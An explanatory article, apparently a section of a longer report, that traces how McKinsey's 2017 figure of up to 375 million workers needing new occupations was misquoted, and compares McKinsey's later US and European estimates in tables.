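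## How was the figure misquoted, and what has replaced it?

Journalists and other writers changed the 375 million figure in several ways, and some of the changes began in McKinsey's own publications. Nothing has directly replaced it, because McKinsey's best-known later estimates cover only one region or a few countries. For the United States, McKinsey's latest central estimate is 11 million workers by 2035, compared with its 2017 range of 16 million to 54 million by 2030.

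### How the wording changed

McKinsey was the first to give only the upper number. Headings in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* refer to "up to 375 million" workers, and in January 2018 MGI opened its article on retraining with the same number.

The report's wording varies, and the strongest version ("will need") spread quickly. On 12 December 2017, SwissCognitive reposted *Artificial intelligence to transform workplace sooner than expected* from the recruitment publisher Hunt Scanlon. The article gave both ends of the range but said that these workers "will have to switch occupational categories". A reader would conclude that at least 75 million people were certain to be affected, although MGI's slowest scenario has fewer than 10 million.

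McKinsey made the opposite mistake in its web summary of the report, attributing the figure of less than 10 million to a "trendline adoption scenario". That figure is for the slowest adoption scenario, while "trendline" is MGI's name for its assumption about labour demand. Readers of the summary could think that hardly anyone would have to switch occupations if current trends continued.

Some headlines described workers who might need to switch occupations as displaced. Fox Business' *Robots could displace 375 million workers by 2030* makes this mistake in its headline, but the article correctly quotes MGI on workers who "may need to switch occupational categories". Technology Magazine's *375mn jobs to be displaced by automation by 2030* has the same mismatch between headline and article, and its headline also changes workers to jobs. Neither page shows a date. Axios' *100 million workers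 — displaced* (2021) made the same mistake in February 2021, in the headline of a story about a newer McKinsey estimate of people who may need new occupations.

"375 million displaced" sounds more alarming than MGI's actual finding, but MGI's displacement estimate for the same scenario was 800 million, more than twice as many.

Other outlets led with the 800 million figure and left out the number of workers who would need to switch occupations. For example, on 29 November 2017 TechCentral, a South African technology site, ran a Bloomberg story under the headline "Automation could kill 800m jobs worldwide". The story gives a figure of 400 million for slower automation and explains that displaced workers would have other jobs to go to, often after learning new skills.

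Bloomberg's reporter wrote that as many as 800 million workers may lose their jobs. MGI had counted full-time equivalents, so this isn't quite right, but McKinsey's web summary also refers to 400 million to 800 million "individuals" who could be displaced and need new jobs. The word "kill" in the headline is harder to defend, since it suggests a net loss and MGI expected new demand to make up for the lost jobs in most countries.

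The figure has also been quoted without its source. Richter (2025), in *The Global Reskilling Revolution*, an article for the conference organiser Horasis, cites the OECD's estimate that automation will eliminate 14 percent of jobs. In the next sentence, Richter writes that "roughly 375 million are expected to migrate to new work roles", without mentioning MGI. A reader would naturally credit the OECD with both numbers.

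Richter's article also presents an old scenario as a current forecast. It replaces "up to" with "roughly" and omits both the assumption of very fast adoption and the fact that the estimate was more than seven years old. MGI made the estimate before the arrival of the generative AI that readers in 2025 would have had in mind.

In a short Discover article, *The Big Caveat on AI and Future Work*, Hsu tied both numbers to their scenarios and noted that fewer than 10 million people change careers in the slowest one. Hsu made one small error, describing the scenarios by the percentage of "jobs" automated when MGI meant work activities. Hsu also argued that retraining would be worthwhile even if machines displaced nobody, so the argument depends less on the exact number.

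These examples are too few to show which mistake is the most common.

### McKinsey's later estimates

| Published | Countries | May need a new occupation | By | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom, United States | Over 100 million | 2030 | Includes lasting effects of the pandemic |
| July 2023 | United States | 11.8 million | 2030 | Generative AI speeds up automation |
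| May 2024 | Europe | Up to 12 million | 2030 | Generative AI speeds up automation |
| May 2024 | United States | Almost 12 million | 2030 | Generative AI speeds up automation |
| September 2026 | United States | 11 million (6 to 16 million) | 2035 | Base case, with a range for the pace of adoption and its effect on labour demand |

Lund co-wrote the 2021 report, and Axios credited her with the US portion of the estimate, 17 million. She explained that in normal times a restaurant host who lost a job could become an assistant manager in a clothing shop. After the pandemic, with more people working and shopping from home, restaurants and shops would both have fewer customers, so the host would have to look for work outside both industries.

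The headline of The Hill's *100M workers in eight nations may need to change occupations by 2030* attributes all 100 million changes to COVID-19. But the article reports that the pandemic had led McKinsey to raise its estimate by 12 percent, or about 11 million people. McKinsey would therefore have expected roughly 90 million people to change occupations without the pandemic.

Even 90 million is more than the 75 million in MGI's 2017 midpoint, which covered 46 countries instead of eight. This is probably partly because in 2021 MGI counted workers who need new *occupations*, and a person can change occupation without leaving one of the broad categories it used in 2017. In MGI's 2023 estimate for the United States, about 9 million of the 11.8 million workers who may need a different line of work would also change category. If the same ratio held in all eight countries, 100 million would shrink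 to about 76 million.

That still doesn't fully explain the difference, because five of the eight countries accounted for only 45 million in the 2017 midpoint. Between the two reports, the American number rose only from 16 million to 17 million, while India's rose from 3 million to 18 million, the figure The Hindu quoted from an MGI press release. Neither the pandemic nor a finer unit seems likely to produce a sixfold increase, so MGI probably also changed its assumptions about automation or job growth in emerging economies.

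McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* estimated that 12 million occupational shifts were still to come after 2022, on top of the 8.6 million that MGI calculated had already taken place since 2019. Together they come to about 20 million, which MGI described as almost 25 percent above its earlier estimate. The 12 million is therefore not a drop from the previous American estimate of 17 million.

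Later wording also made this estimate sound more certain. MGI wrote that the 12 million transitions "may be needed". *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* (Confino, 2023), a Fortune article, referred in its headline to AI "forcing 12 million job switches". McKinsey's own *Will generative AI be good for US workers* stated that almost 12 million changes "will need to take place".

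In a June 2024 newsletter, McKinsey (2024) reported up to 12 million job transitions for Europe and almost 12 million for the United States, or nearly 24 million in all. A month later, it wrote in a new note at the top of its 2017 web summary that up to 12 million workers "in Europe and the United States" would need to change jobs. Most readers would take this as a combined total, but it is about half the total in the newsletter.

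*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which does not list Lund as an author, gives the latest estimate. In its base case, automation reduces demand for American labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over ten years, growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million, and about 11 million workers have to change occupation. The base case is in the middle of the paper's range of 6 million to 16 million, so that range is much safer to quote than "75 million to 375 million", whose lower figure is the midpoint estimate.

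They also estimate how much training the switchers would need, which the 2017 figure did not cover. They found that only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half would face large skill gaps, lower wages or the need for a new credential. If those shares apply to the 11 million, a little over 1.5 million people would have an easy move and about 5 million a hard one. Far more people would need to learn new things without switching occupations, because over 70 percent of workers could spend more than 15 percent of their time on new tasks.

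### Has the American estimate fallen?

The estimates cover periods of different lengths, so it helps to divide each by the number of years:

| American estimate | Period | Workers switching | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, midpoint | 2016–2030 | 16 million | 1.1 million |
| 2017, fastest | 2016–2030 | 54 million | 3.9 million |
| 2023 | 2022–2030 | 11.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 2026, base case | Ten years to 2035 | 11 million | 1.1 million |
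| 2026, range | Ten years to 2035 | 6–16 million | 0.6–1.6 million |

On this rough measure, McKinsey's central estimate for the United States is about the same as in 2017. However, the top of the 2026 range is less than half the annual pace of the fastest 2017 scenario, the source of the 375 million figure.

Changes in method could account for much of this. Ramírez and colleagues dropped the 2017 rule that an occupation loses jobs in proportion to its automated hours, arguing that automating work "does not translate directly into job losses". They also list jobs that nobody can yet imagine as a factor in their estimates, whereas the 2017 count left out entirely new occupations. Both changes would tend to lower the estimated number of workers switching occupations.

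The change of unit has the opposite effect. Ramírez and colleagues count moves between occupations, which should give a higher number than counting moves between MGI's 58 categories. With the 2017 unit, their estimate would probably be below 11 million, so the central estimate may have fallen after all. It's impossible to say by how much without running both models on the same data.

McKinsey's descriptions of the American numbers have changed more than the numbers themselves. In 2024 it called almost 12 million transitions by 2030 "in line with the prepandemic norm". In 2026 it projected slightly fewer transitions over a longer period, but wrote that the coming change may require the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in the country's history.

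The two statements use different measures. According to Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, the 2026 report estimates that about 770,000 workers a year would have to move to an entirely different field, such as from retail to healthcare, which is 3.6 times the historical average. The 2024 comparison was with all changes of occupation. People can therefore make the transition sound routine or unprecedented by choosing which comparison to cite.

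### Can anyone check the 375 million yet?

The estimate can't be tested yet, and perhaps won't be testable in 2030 either. It assumes the fastest adoption of automation that MGI considered, so if far fewer people switch occupations, the reason may be that companies automated more slowly. A proper test would need to measure adoption in 46 countries, sort their jobs into the same 58 categories, and apply a counting rule that MGI never published. It would also have to account for people who needed to switch but didn't because they retired early or gave up looking for work.

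Data on actual switching are thin even for the United States. MGI derived its 8.6 million shifts between 2019 and 2022 from net changes in employment by occupation, and it acknowledged that individual moves are impossible to trace. If restaurants employed 100,000 fewer people and warehouses 100,000 more, MGI would count 100,000 shifts, but some restaurant workers may have retired and some warehouse workers may have come straight from school. MGI also said it was unclear how many of the new higher-paying jobs went to people moving up and how many to new entrants.

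Gioino reports a much smaller figure from the 2026 study for the same years, about 788,000 moves a year between fields, or some 2.4 million in total. McKinsey uses this figure to argue that the 770,000 a year it now expects is manageable, since the country went through a similar upheaval during the pandemic without lasting damage. The comparison is encouraging, but the pandemic surge lasted three years, when employers were short of staff and willing to train people without experience, while McKinsey now expects a similar pace for a decade.

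These moves are also weak evidence of automation's effects. The 2019–22 period was almost over when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the biggest losses were in restaurants, shops and offices, where the pandemic is an obvious cause. People also change jobs for better pay, for family reasons, or because their employer has closed. Americans quit about 99 million jobs in 2021 and 2022, more than ten times the number of occupational shifts MGI found over three years. To attribute a move to automation, a researcher would need to know what the worker would have done without it.

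The opposite mistake is also possible. A company that automates its checkouts may stop hiring cashiers and wait for its current ones to leave. Automation then shrinks the occupation without forcing any cashier to switch occupations, and the people most affected are those who would otherwise have been hired.

An older forecast gives some idea of how accurate such estimates are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the National Academies, America's main scientific advisory body, revisits Frey and Osborne's claim that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They had put the probability at 97 percent or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, but employment in that group grew by 19 percent in the seven years after their paper was published in 2017. The report calls consultancies' forecasts of AI's effect on total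 employment "highly speculative" and criticises the press for covering them "credulously".

This is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute MGI's estimate. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could take over but did not model new demand, whereas MGI did. The employment figures also seem to cover only firms that sell accounting services, so they would miss a bookkeeper who works for a builder. They also end in 2024, too early to show much of what recent AI will do.

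The technology has advanced faster than MGI expected, most clearly in handling language, which was an obstacle to automation in 2017. When MGI added generative AI to its American model in 2023, its estimate of the share of working hours that could be automated by 2030 rose from 21.5 percent to 29.5 percent.

The increase in automatable hours did not lead to an equally large rise in occupational switching. The share of hours that could be automated rose most, by 14 to 16 percentage points, in science and engineering, education, the creative professions, and business and law, where MGI expected jobs to keep growing. It expected almost 10 million of the 12 million transitions to come from food service, customer service and sales, office support, and production, where it already expected employment to fall.

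Whether the professional groups keep growing depends on how companies use the technology and how much more work their customers want. A law firm that uses AI to take on more cases with the same staff won't need any of its lawyers to switch occupations, but if clients want no more legal work than before, the firm will need fewer lawyers, and MGI's estimate of how many professionals must switch would be too low.
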